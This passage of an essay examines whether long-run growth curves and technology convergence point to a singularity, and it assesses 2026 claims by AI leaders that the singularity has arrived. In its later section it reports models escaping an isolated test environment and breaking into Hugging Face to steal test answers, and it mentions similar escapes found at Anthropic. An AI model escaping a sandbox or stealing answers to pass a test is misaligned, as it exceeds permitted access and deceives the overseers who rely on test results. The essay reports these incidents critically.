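As with a single technology, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the total power is above 1, which here means h above 0.5.

| Time t | No help (h = 0) | Weak help (h = 0.25) | Threshold (h = 0.5) | Strong help (h = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.72 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 4 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 16 |
| 30 | 6.25 | 9.38 | 20.1 | 256 |
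| 40 | 9 | 16 | 54.6 | no finite value |

If two technologies help each other only weakly, both improve faster than they would separately, but their growth doesn't run away. With strong help it does, even if each technology would slow down on its own. Convergence could therefore in principle produce a mathematical singularity that neither technology could produce alone.

A runaway is easier to reach with more technologies. Suppose each field gets only weak help, with a power of 0.25, from each of the others. With two fields, the total power is 0.75. With three, it is exactly 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and with four it is 1.25, which gives a runaway. This is about the best mathematical argument anyone could make for the four fields of NBIC.

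One slow field can undermine the argument. If biotechnology stops advancing because clinical trials take years, the power for the remaining three fields drops back to 1. The model also assumes that every field helps every other one equally, which is very unlikely. A better chip helps cognitive scientists far more than a theory of memory helps chip makers. Nobody has measured h for any real pair of technologies, so the model can show what a runaway would require but not whether one will happen.

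Friction also matters, though less than it might seem. One of the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* is that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly and power supplies fail. Whether it does depends on the term. Under the hyperbolic law dx/dt = 0.1x², a quantity that starts at x = 1 reaches infinity at t = 10. Subtracting 0.05x for friction only delays this until about t = 13.9. Subtracting 0.001x³ instead makes x level off at 100. Subtracting 0.2x would prevent any growth, because friction would exceed the driving force at the start. Once x is growing, resistance prevents the singularity only if it increases faster than the driving force.

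Whether converging technologies have become a runaway process depends on how much of the work of improvement they do themselves, and whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The number of new products doesn't measure either.

Existing measures of convergence mostly track things other than acceleration. Hacklin and colleagues, in *Making of Convergence*, studied 257,641 articles published between 1954 and 2009 from two scientific communities, one in computing and one in communications. Their data can show researchers crossing between fields and reusing knowledge, but researchers can do a great deal of both without their work speeding up.

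The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) is mainly a guide for businesses. It looks for promising pairings among eight fields, including AI, robotics and quantum technologies, and distinguishes three stages: combination, convergence and compounding. In compounding, wider adoption lowers costs, which attracts still more users. Unlike a runaway process, this growth slows when nearly everyone who wants the product has it.

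### Two mergers compared

The smartphone is probably the most successful convergence of the last thirty years. It combines a telephone, a computer, a camera, a satellite receiver and several motion sensors, which used to come from separate industries. It also had a feedback loop, because good phones sold in huge numbers and the sales paid for better and cheaper components for the next phones. As in Rosenberg's factories, the components then spread to other products, such as drones and virtual-reality headsets.

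But the phone contributed almost nothing to the design of its successor. Engineers might have saved a little time by using one to answer messages or look something up, but they designed the chips and software on other computers, and a phone with a better camera did not make them better at it. Annual sales stopped growing about ten years after the first iPhone, and new models now differ from last year's in ways many owners struggle to notice. We would expect this from convergence with a very small h. The metaverse would combine even more technologies, but to amount to a singularity it would have to contribute much more to the design of its successor than the phone did.

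AI and chip design also began with ordinary convergence, in which one industry uses what another has learned, as happened with the sewing machine and the bicycle. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers found that the same chips were excellent for training neural networks. Money from AI then paid for chips designed specifically for it.

AI is different because it can do some of the designing. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. It had also sped up part of the software for training Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This closed the feedback loop, but the feedback was weak. If each generation cut training time by another 1%, it would still be about 60% of the original after 50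 generations.

AI has become much more capable since then, but the strongest evidence of acceleration, METR's study of Anthropic, concerns software, not chips. The chip loop is slower than the software loop, and the machines in chip factories depend on optics, chemistry and precision engineering that AI has hardly begun to take over. Chip manufacturing could therefore be the slow field that prevents runaway growth in the others.

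The use of AI in chip design is already a case of convergence. It meets the first half of the test because the combined system helps improve itself. The second half, whether each round of better chips will bring the next one sooner, is still unknown. If design time falls from two years to two months but manufacturing time stays the same, the pace of progress will rise once and then level off.

### A break in history without a runaway

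Converging technologies might bring a historical boundary without runaway progress. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann argues that technology has not been accelerating. He compares his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime mattered much less. Whether or not this comparison disproves acceleration, it shows that several technologies of limited power can together transform life within one lifetime.

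The case for a break is strongest where a combination of technologies only has to work once. Suppose that AI becomes good enough at designing viruses, and DNA synthesis machines become cheap enough, for a small group to make a pathogen that kills most of humanity. Human affairs could not continue on the old pattern after that, even if neither technology ever improved again.

A combination of technologies could also change people themselves. Natural selection has barely changed the human mind in recorded history, and nearly everything historians know about politics, love and war assumes a mind like ours. If people could take in a whole book at once or share thoughts directly, that assumption would fail even if the technology then stopped improving. Vinge thought that people would never properly absorb a glut of new technology without greater minds, which this kind of convergence would supply.

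These are good reasons to think convergence could be enough, but they depend on particular combinations with particular effects. Anyone who predicts a break from convergence has to name the technologies, explain what they would do together and say why people could not adapt to the result or prevent it. Most mergers would fail the second requirement. The grandmother's would fail the third, since she lived through all those changes and in 1924 became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car.

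## Do long-run growth curves point to a boundary in human history?

In *Doomsday* (1960), the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster calculated with Mora and Amiot that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. People who expect converging technologies to cause a different kind of break in history rarely say when it will happen.

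That Friday has passed, and about 8.3 billion people were alive that day, according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026). Von Foerster's curve failed, but researchers have since found similar curves in the history of economic output, one of which reaches infinity around 2047.

### Infinitely many people

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might do the opposite, because they can talk to each other and form coalitions. A society that cooperates closely enough plays against nature almost as a single player, and a bigger player may be better at beating hunger and disease. So they let the growth rate rise with the population N:

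growth rate = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants.

They then looked for the constants that best fitted 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. If t is the year, the solution is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

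In 1960, for example, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power of 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is about 2.8 billion people.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
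| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

The curve's typical error over two thousand years was only about 7%, and it reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The 0.87 falls in mid-November, and the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Two other jokes in the paper are that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and that the formula, run backwards, gives a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

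They were more serious about the warning. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted people to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. The forecast was conditional on this not happening, and they hoped it would turn out to be false.

### Why the population curve failed

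For about thirty years, the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay that the economist Javier Birchenall published in *Science* this October. He points out that demographers repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbolic curve did better. The population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s.

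The pattern behind the formula, in which a larger population grew faster, had broken down long before that. Bradshaw (2026) found that it broke down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate consistently fell as the population rose. The population stayed above the formula's curve for another three decades because it was already above it and at first still grew faster than the formula required. Anyone watching only the total would have noticed the change very late. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

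Much of the earlier acceleration had come from falling death rates, especially among children. As the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, this could not continue at the same pace once child mortality was low. Fertility then fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today, largely because women gained education, jobs and contraception. Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for something close to this, but they deserve little credit for it. In Popular Science, the demographer Dean Spears argues that birth rates would probably have fallen even without China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations, which panic about overpopulation helped bring about.

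Biological limits on reproduction would have kept the population from following the curve anyway. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population. For the world's population to grow by 14% in 2020, as the curve implied, each of them would have had to have a baby every 21 months, and nobody could have died.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the fast hyperbolic growth lasted only from about 1700 to 2000, along a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Von Foerster therefore overestimated how well Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday, since even data up to 1700 can put it eleven centuries too late.

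To avoid the infinity, Yakovenko replaces the time remaining, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²),

which never reaches zero. The population then peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 and falls in the same way as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. This is a neat repair, but the fall comes from the shape of the square root, and no fact about families went into it. The world already seems to have passed 8.2 billion, and the projection that Kosmo cites has the population growing until the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion.

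Extrapolating the current decline in births is no safer. Birchenall offers his own doomsday, which assumes that the whole world shrinks at Japan's rate of 0.77% a year and has the last person gone by 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would actually leave about two million people on that date.)

### An economy that doubles every three weeks

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, has kept growing fast even though population growth has slowed. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Vinge's timing, thinks output's history looks like a series of separate periods of exponential growth.

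In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) divides two million years of output into three modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson writes that output doubled about every 15 years over the last century, and that industry may eventually settle at a doubling time of about six years. If a new mode were a hundred times as fast as that, output would double about every three weeks.

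His forecasts have varied. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he thought the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. Even doubling every four years would be faster than any growth the world economy has had. If it doubled every month, the economy would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

The boundaries in Hanson's model are the changes from one growth mode to the next, and nothing in it becomes infinite. People have already lived through two of these changes, and the model gives a rough idea of when to expect a third. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820. If it grows a few hundredfold during the industrial mode, as it did during earlier modes, one or two doublings are left. At the recent pace, those would take 20 to 40 years.

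Two changes of mode are very little to generalise from, however, and the first happened so long ago that nobody measured it. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". His statement in 2000 that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode seems about right.

### Roodman's infinity in 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) returned to describing growth with a single accelerating curve. Roodman worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how seriously to take the possibility of explosive growth. His figures for world output rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

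Von Foerster's curve was smooth, but Roodman added random shocks, so each run of his model produces a different history. In one run the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Nearly every run that started from 2019 reached infinity, though Roodman had hoped the shocks would make that possible but not inevitable. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

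The model is more conventional than its result. Economists usually describe output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. They avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. Roodman instead lets people invest in technology, as they do in the other inputs. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output, and invests enough over a generation to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Over the three generations, output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

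Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each point from earlier data alone. If it described history well, the actual figures would be scattered evenly across the range of its predictions. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of that range, and all four figures since 1990 were low. So the model would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution or the slower growth of recent decades.

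The slowdown shows in how long output takes to double. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling after the year 1 took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The eighth took 15 and ended in 1975. On average, each took about 0.55 times as long as the one before. Had that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would have fitted into the next 18 years, and output would have become infinite in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

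Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why. For most of the last 10,000 years, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer. Then richer people began to have fewer children, so more output stopped producing more people, weakening the feedback loop. Both curves therefore failed for much the same reason. On Davidson's argument, growth could accelerate again if AI can do people's work, including research. More output could then buy more workers, and more quickly than before, because building a data centre takes less time than raising a child.

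I think this is a much better reason to take explosive growth seriously than the fit of any curve. It is also a reason to watch whether AI replaces human researchers, because if it doesn't, there is no obvious way for the old acceleration to resume.

Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a forecast. For example, the model assumes that new ideas spread instantly. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than it looks and might shoot up or crash. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he contrasts the long historical record with the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as populations stop growing and fewer poor countries have catching up to do.

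The model is easy to test in the meantime. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* notes that the model gives an even chance of output growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus tests economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. He uses the word for a point after which growth speeds up sharply because improvements in computing spread through the economy. He first published the tests in 2015.

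Whether this can happen depends on how easily computers can replace everything else, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses can keep replacing workers with cheap computing. If it is below 1, whichever of computing and labour is scarce holds back the whole economy. Suppose the two start out equally important, the amount of labour stays the same, and computing becomes a million times as plentiful. With an elasticity of 1.25, output grows about 42,000-fold. With an elasticity of 0.8, it grows only 14-fold, and no amount of computing could raise it more than 16-fold.

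Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that made capital 10% more productive every year. Economic growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed constant. Nordhaus used models like this to work out six things that should happen as a singularity approaches.

| Expected near a singularity | What the statistics showed |
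|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Its growth was slowing |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Their growth was slowing |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Capital goods quickly become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling only slowly |
| Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital | Their share was rising, but would take about a century to get there |
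| Information technology makes up most capital | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |

Hanson counted four of the six as failures. The other two trends are moving in the right direction, but very slowly, and *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the result as no singularity before 2100.

That date is less reliable than the tests. They are a sensible way to find out whether a singularity has already begun to change the whole economy, but they would probably miss one that was about to start. AI could double the speed of research at a few companies, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, without visibly affecting national productivity for some time. Nordhaus's data also come from before AI could do much research. Rerunning the same six tests every few years would be more useful than extrapolating from the old results.

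### From a curve to a boundary

All of these curves depend on guesses about the distant past, mostly the same ones. Roodman quotes the historians behind one widely used set of population figures, who say they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." His output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of what a person needs to survive. For most of history, the output curve is therefore largely the population curve in different units, and hardly independent evidence.

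The date of the infinity is also flexible. Yakovenko describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three dates worked with slightly different powers in the formula. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a "reasonably nice fit" with 2100. Hanson's exponentials, which have no infinity, also fit the history of output.

Choosing milestones instead of a curve leaves the same problem, as the arguments over Kurzweil's chart showed. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, assumes that history had to get through six "hard steps" and calculates that the Industrial Revolution began in about 1700. Yakovenko's two curves cross at nearly the same time, in the 1690s. The agreement is interesting, but Naudé's calculation depends on the decision to count six steps.

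Even if one of the curves had been exactly right up to now, it wouldn't follow that a break in history was coming. The infinity only gives a date by which the old pattern must end, and the population pattern ended about sixty years before that date, when couples began to have fewer children. This changed family life enormously, but people could still understand the world afterwards. On the predicted doomsday, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

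A growth curve can also stay smooth through a break in history. On Roodman's chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from one long rise. The Spanish conquest ended the Aztec Empire in 1521, but the line for world output barely moved, because a world total can hide a boundary that only some people cross.

Birchenall thinks predictions about AI call for the same caution. Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes him as saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration. He is right that a trend is not a law of nature. But Ediev suggests in the same article that von Foerster's curve may have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge and more knowledge kept more people alive. The curve matched population growth for as long as that loop lasted.

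### Would people notice?

History might also cross a boundary when something new begins to shape events, even if growth doesn't change. Vinge thought of superhuman minds this way. Roodman gives language as an older example, although he doesn't call it a boundary. Before language, a better way to make a handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever invented it. Once people could talk, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, they could pass an idea to anyone. This may be the most important change in the human past, but it caused no explosion in growth, and about thirty thousand years later there were still only about 4 million people.

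The next change of this kind might come when AI makes most of the discoveries and decisions that matter. Such a change matches the remark about human affairs that Ulam recalled from his talk with von Neumann better than any growth curve does, but it is harder to define. Markets and large bureaucracies already produce results that nobody chose, so someone could argue that people lost control of events centuries ago.

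Whether people are still in control may depend on whether they could take the decisions back. For example, government ministers who let an AI draft their budget are still in charge if they can understand the draft and reject it, but they have lost control if nobody understands the budget well enough to change it safely, even if they still sign it.

People have often been slow to notice such changes. Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, but Britain was then beginning to escape that trap. The phrase "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s. As Cohen says, nobody knew in the early 1960s that population growth was reaching its all-time peak, although governments were counting people more carefully than ever.

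Hanson expects a new growth mode to take over in about five years once it begins, and nobody could overlook an economy that doubled every month. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI would be much easier to miss, because each step might save money and work well, and people who grew up after the early steps would find them normal. They could still check every few years whether they were able to reverse earlier steps, and they would learn more from that than from the growth rate of world output.

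## What do people mean when they say the singularity has arrived?

Several of the people who build AI say the singularity has already arrived. In a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Three days earlier, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, had posted "We are in the Singularity" on the social network X. Neither remark included a definition, so nobody can check whether they are right.

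### Three schools that contradict one another

Yudkowsky (2007) was already complaining that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He divided the ideas into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so it changes faster and faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
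| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after that | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, until intelligence is far beyond ours | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose somebody extends Moore's law to 2099, long after machines have become more intelligent than people. If the event horizon school is right, the forecast is worthless, because people can't predict what a superhuman mind will do. If there is an intelligence explosion, progress will be much faster than the forecast, because it speeds up once machines do the thinking.

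Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose people make one improvement to AI, and each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more. The total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,

and then the chain dies out. With 0.99 the total is 100, and with 1 or more it has no limit until physics imposes one. So AI could multiply the work of human researchers by ten without any runaway, and progress would fade soon after the people stopped. Living through that would be astonishing, and many people would probably call it the singularity.

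Only the intelligence explosion has a clear threshold. An exponential curve has no special point, so someone who believes only in accelerating change has no reason to say that the singularity arrived on a particular date. If the singularity is an event horizon, it does arrive on a particular date, but the people crossing it can't tell when.

Other writers have counted more than three meanings. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, listed nine in a 2010 overview of models of the singularity. They include superhuman intelligence that need not improve itself, a shift to new forms of organisation, infinite progress, and the point at which growth is fastest and begins to slow down. The last two are almost opposites. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the slowing-down version because nothing followed from it as a definition, and he thought a school of thought needed premises and a conclusion.

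Sandberg's colleague Nick Bostrom abandoned the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because people had used it confusedly in many senses and it had picked up a utopian, almost religious aura. He preferred more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion". This is good advice, because a claim like "superintelligence has arrived" is specific enough to be false.

### Altman's gentle version

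Altman had said much the same thing a year before the podcast. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment AI begins to improve itself, and people argue about whether it will be fast or slow. Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow ("or at least, slowish") camp and reported that others accused him of shameless hype.

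All three schools appear in the essay. The event horizon is in the first sentence. Altman then says that today's tools will help people build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he concedes that it is different from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is the accelerating change school's view.

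In their strong forms, these claims are inconsistent. Altman says we have passed the event horizon, but he also forecasts what comes after it. He expected AI systems to work out novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027. The 2026 forecast was right, which is to his credit, but it counts against an event horizon in Vinge's sense, beyond which the future can't be predicted. Altman's description of a smooth curve has the same problem as Kurzweil's "knee", because an observer in 1950 could have written it too.

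Altman's event horizon makes more sense as a point of no return. He stresses how normal life still seems, just as a traveller would notice nothing at the edge of a black hole, but he doesn't explain why people could no longer turn back. A possible reason appeared in July 2026, when more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as writing in the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, companies are unlikely to turn back one at a time. But the obstacle is political, so unlike a traveller who has crossed an event horizon, they could still turn back if governments made them do it together.

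Whether the singularity will be gentle is also open to dispute. Altman reassures readers that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, notes that people plausibly did both in 10,000 BCE, so a future could fit this description and still differ from the present in almost every other way. He also rejects the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, comparing some changes to decapitation, which no one can adapt to.

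Altman expects people and machines to merge slowly. Mowshowitz answers with chess, where humans working with computers could beat the best computers until the humans no longer added anything. This is a good warning that a partnership can be temporary. But chess has a fixed goal, and people may remain useful for longer in work where somebody has to decide the goal.

### The statements of 2026

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Musk had been saying since January 2026 that the singularity was here. His July post responded to another post about recent advances in AI, and in a later post he gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." By that standard the singularity began decades ago, since pocket calculators were already superhuman at arithmetic.

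On 23 March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) had effectively been achieved. The term usually means AI that matches people at intellectual work in general. Shivam counts Huang's statement as one of four "declarations" about the singularity, but it was about AGI, and Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His two views are consistent, because a machine could match an ordinary person at every intellectual task and still be no help in designing its successor.

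On 20 May Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he was forecasting that the singularity is near. His was the most careful of these statements, although the word "foothills" leaves open how near.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Musk's post came the next day, three days before Altman's podcast, although some reports describe Musk as endorsing Altman's remark.

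Altman's own words can be interpreted in many ways. Zahn (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, quotes him as saying that this is "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". Zahn took the singularity to mean that AI can improve itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to mean that AI surpasses humans, and The Week explained it as the point where people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. AI could meet Zahn's definition without meeting either of the others, for example if it made tiny improvements to itself but was still worse than people at most things.

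Axios gave the least demanding definition of the singularity, "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". AlphaEvolve arguably met it in 2025 by cutting the training time of its own underlying model by 1%. The same article says that companies have not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the research goals and check the results. Axios also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which commits him only to accelerating change.

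### What the critics replied

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam collects their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In June Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 20 months after the podcast. If the singularity means self-improvement without people, it is still in the future by Altman's own timetable.

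Bostrom was more sympathetic. He compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where everything still seems the same to someone who has just crossed the horizon. But he said working with an AI system is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Because these systems can't yet learn continually from experience, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

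Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take this point further in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), arguing that today's AI can't make itself smarter. A language model's internal settings don't change after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is true of any single model, but Good's machine only had to design a better machine. A model that learns nothing after training could still start an intelligence explosion if it built a better successor. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection is that people still start every round of training.

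Some critics argued that a singularity requires AI to have goals of its own. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, neither of which happened in the breach. But none of the three schools requires this. Good hoped that his machine would be docile, and an obedient machine could design its successor just as well as one with its own goals.

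James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, was the only person in Shivam's account to agree with Altman. He said the breach showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person at OpenAI had launched the test, and that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards, which OpenAI had deliberately reduced, would have stopped the breach.

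How often such things happen may matter more than any one case. Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar escapes. By the autumn, according to a report cited in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", though these included much milder cases than a break-in. Barrat has good reason to worry, but losing control of a machine is not enough for a singularity, since people have also lost control of nuclear reactors.

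Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also tried several definitions of the singularity and concluded that none had been met. People haven't merged with machines, as Kurzweil expected they would. They can still see some way into the future, and they could switch AI off if they wanted to. Marcus once made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about ten things that human-level AI should be able to do. Before the autumn's results in mathematics, Marcus thought current AI could do two of them at most.

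He also points out that some companies cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence against the claim that AI has transformed the economy, but we can infer little from it about the pace of AI research. As Axios notes, even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies and governments adapt slowly.

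### Corrections that need correcting

Vinge's 1993 definition of the Singularity required only superhuman intelligence, and his four routes to it included biology and better interfaces for people. A network of people with amplified intelligence could have brought it about without any self-improving machine. Riemer and Peter write that the term "has a precise meaning", but the one they attribute to Vinge is narrower: machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves, too fast for people to predict or control.

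Other articles make similar mistakes. Shivam credits Good with describing the singularity in 1965, but Good's term was "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky says that Vinge coined the word, although Ulam had used it in print in 1958. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's "unmistakable break", but Kurzweil called the Singularity a period and thought it would look sudden only to people who had not merged with machines, so he and Altman are quite close on this point.

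Both sides appeal to the word's history. It has never had just one meaning, so people who say that Altman has abandoned its one true meaning are wrong, but that doesn't let a speaker use it to mean anything.

### A word for fast progress

Much of the evidence for an arrival is evidence that AI is improving quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete half of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to Shivam, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. This is strong evidence of accelerating change, but a steady doubling gives no reason to date an arrival to any particular month.

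Faster releases are even less convincing evidence. Anthropic took 444 days to go from one leading model to the next, then 186, then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have come out within about seven weeks. Instead, the gaps in 2026 averaged around 60 days. Companies also decide what counts as a new model, partly for marketing reasons.

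Some writers define the singularity without reference to what machines can do. In Insights, a magazine of the Uniting Church in Australia, Adrian Drayton suggests that society may have crossed a "cultural singularity" whether or not computer scientists think AI has crossed a technical one. Governments are rewriting laws, and some universities have given up detecting students' use of AI. This is a weak version of a historical boundary. Institutions also changed their rules for cars and the Internet, so anyone who calls this a singularity has to say what can no longer go on as before.

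In *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems*, an article in The Atlantic, Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel locate the singularity in the people who build the machines rather than in the machines themselves. They see the present turmoil, with its huge investments, competitive pressure and inadequate safeguards, as a human creation, and end with "It's not God in the machine; it's us." This is a fair account of who is responsible, but it doesn't depend on any of the three schools, since people could create just as much turmoil with a technology that had stopped improving.

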